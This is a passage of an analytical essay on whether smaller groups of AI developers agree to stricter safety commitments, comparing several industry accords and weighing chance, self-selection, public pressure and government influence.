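Some evidence suggests that smaller groups accept more demanding terms. The six companies in the accord must hire auditors by a fixed date, while the ten in Paris gave no dates, and the 40 in the alliance write their own standards. But the Frontier Model Forum began with only four companies and required little of them. The large group in Seoul made the strongest promise on paper, to hold back a model that is too dangerous, although each company could choose its own threshold.

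The agreements compared here cover only a narrow range of terms. None has a known penalty for violations or sets a common limit on the speed of development. Small groups may be better at enforcing restraint when members have an incentive to break it, as the theory of repeated games suggests, but that advantage would not show up in agreements that require so little restraint.

There are also too few cases to show whether smaller groups agree to stricter terms. Suppose the terms of four agreements became steadily stricter as the number of members fell. Chance alone would produce that order one time in 24. If one neighbouring pair were out of order, chance would produce a pattern at least as strong one time in six. Both figures understate the probability of a chance pattern, because the agreements are not independent. Anthropic and OpenAI have joined nearly all of them, and five of the accord's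 six signatories had already made the 2023 commitments.

An agreement's terms may also affect how many companies join. Companies that dislike demanding terms can refuse to sign, so strict agreements could have fewer members even if small groups don't find strict terms any easier to accept.

Public pressure changed over the same period. The attack on Hugging Face and the resignations that followed made developers more willing to accept outside checks in late 2026, whatever the size of the group. The accord involves fewer developers and came later than the Seoul commitments, so the record can't show how much of the difference between them is due to group size.

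Governments also had a part in most of these agreements. They chose whom to invite and could threaten regulation, so a company might sign mainly to please them. Of the agreements among frontier developers, only the Frontier Model Forum and the planned standards authority came from the companies themselves. The Forum's terms are loose, and the authority's haven't been set yet.

A fairer test would compare the same companies in groups of different sizes at about the same time. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the accord with four other companies in September and the Paris Call with eight others in November. They accepted outside checks both times, but only the accord, the smaller agreement, now has deadlines. These were added two months after the signing, at a meeting with government officials.
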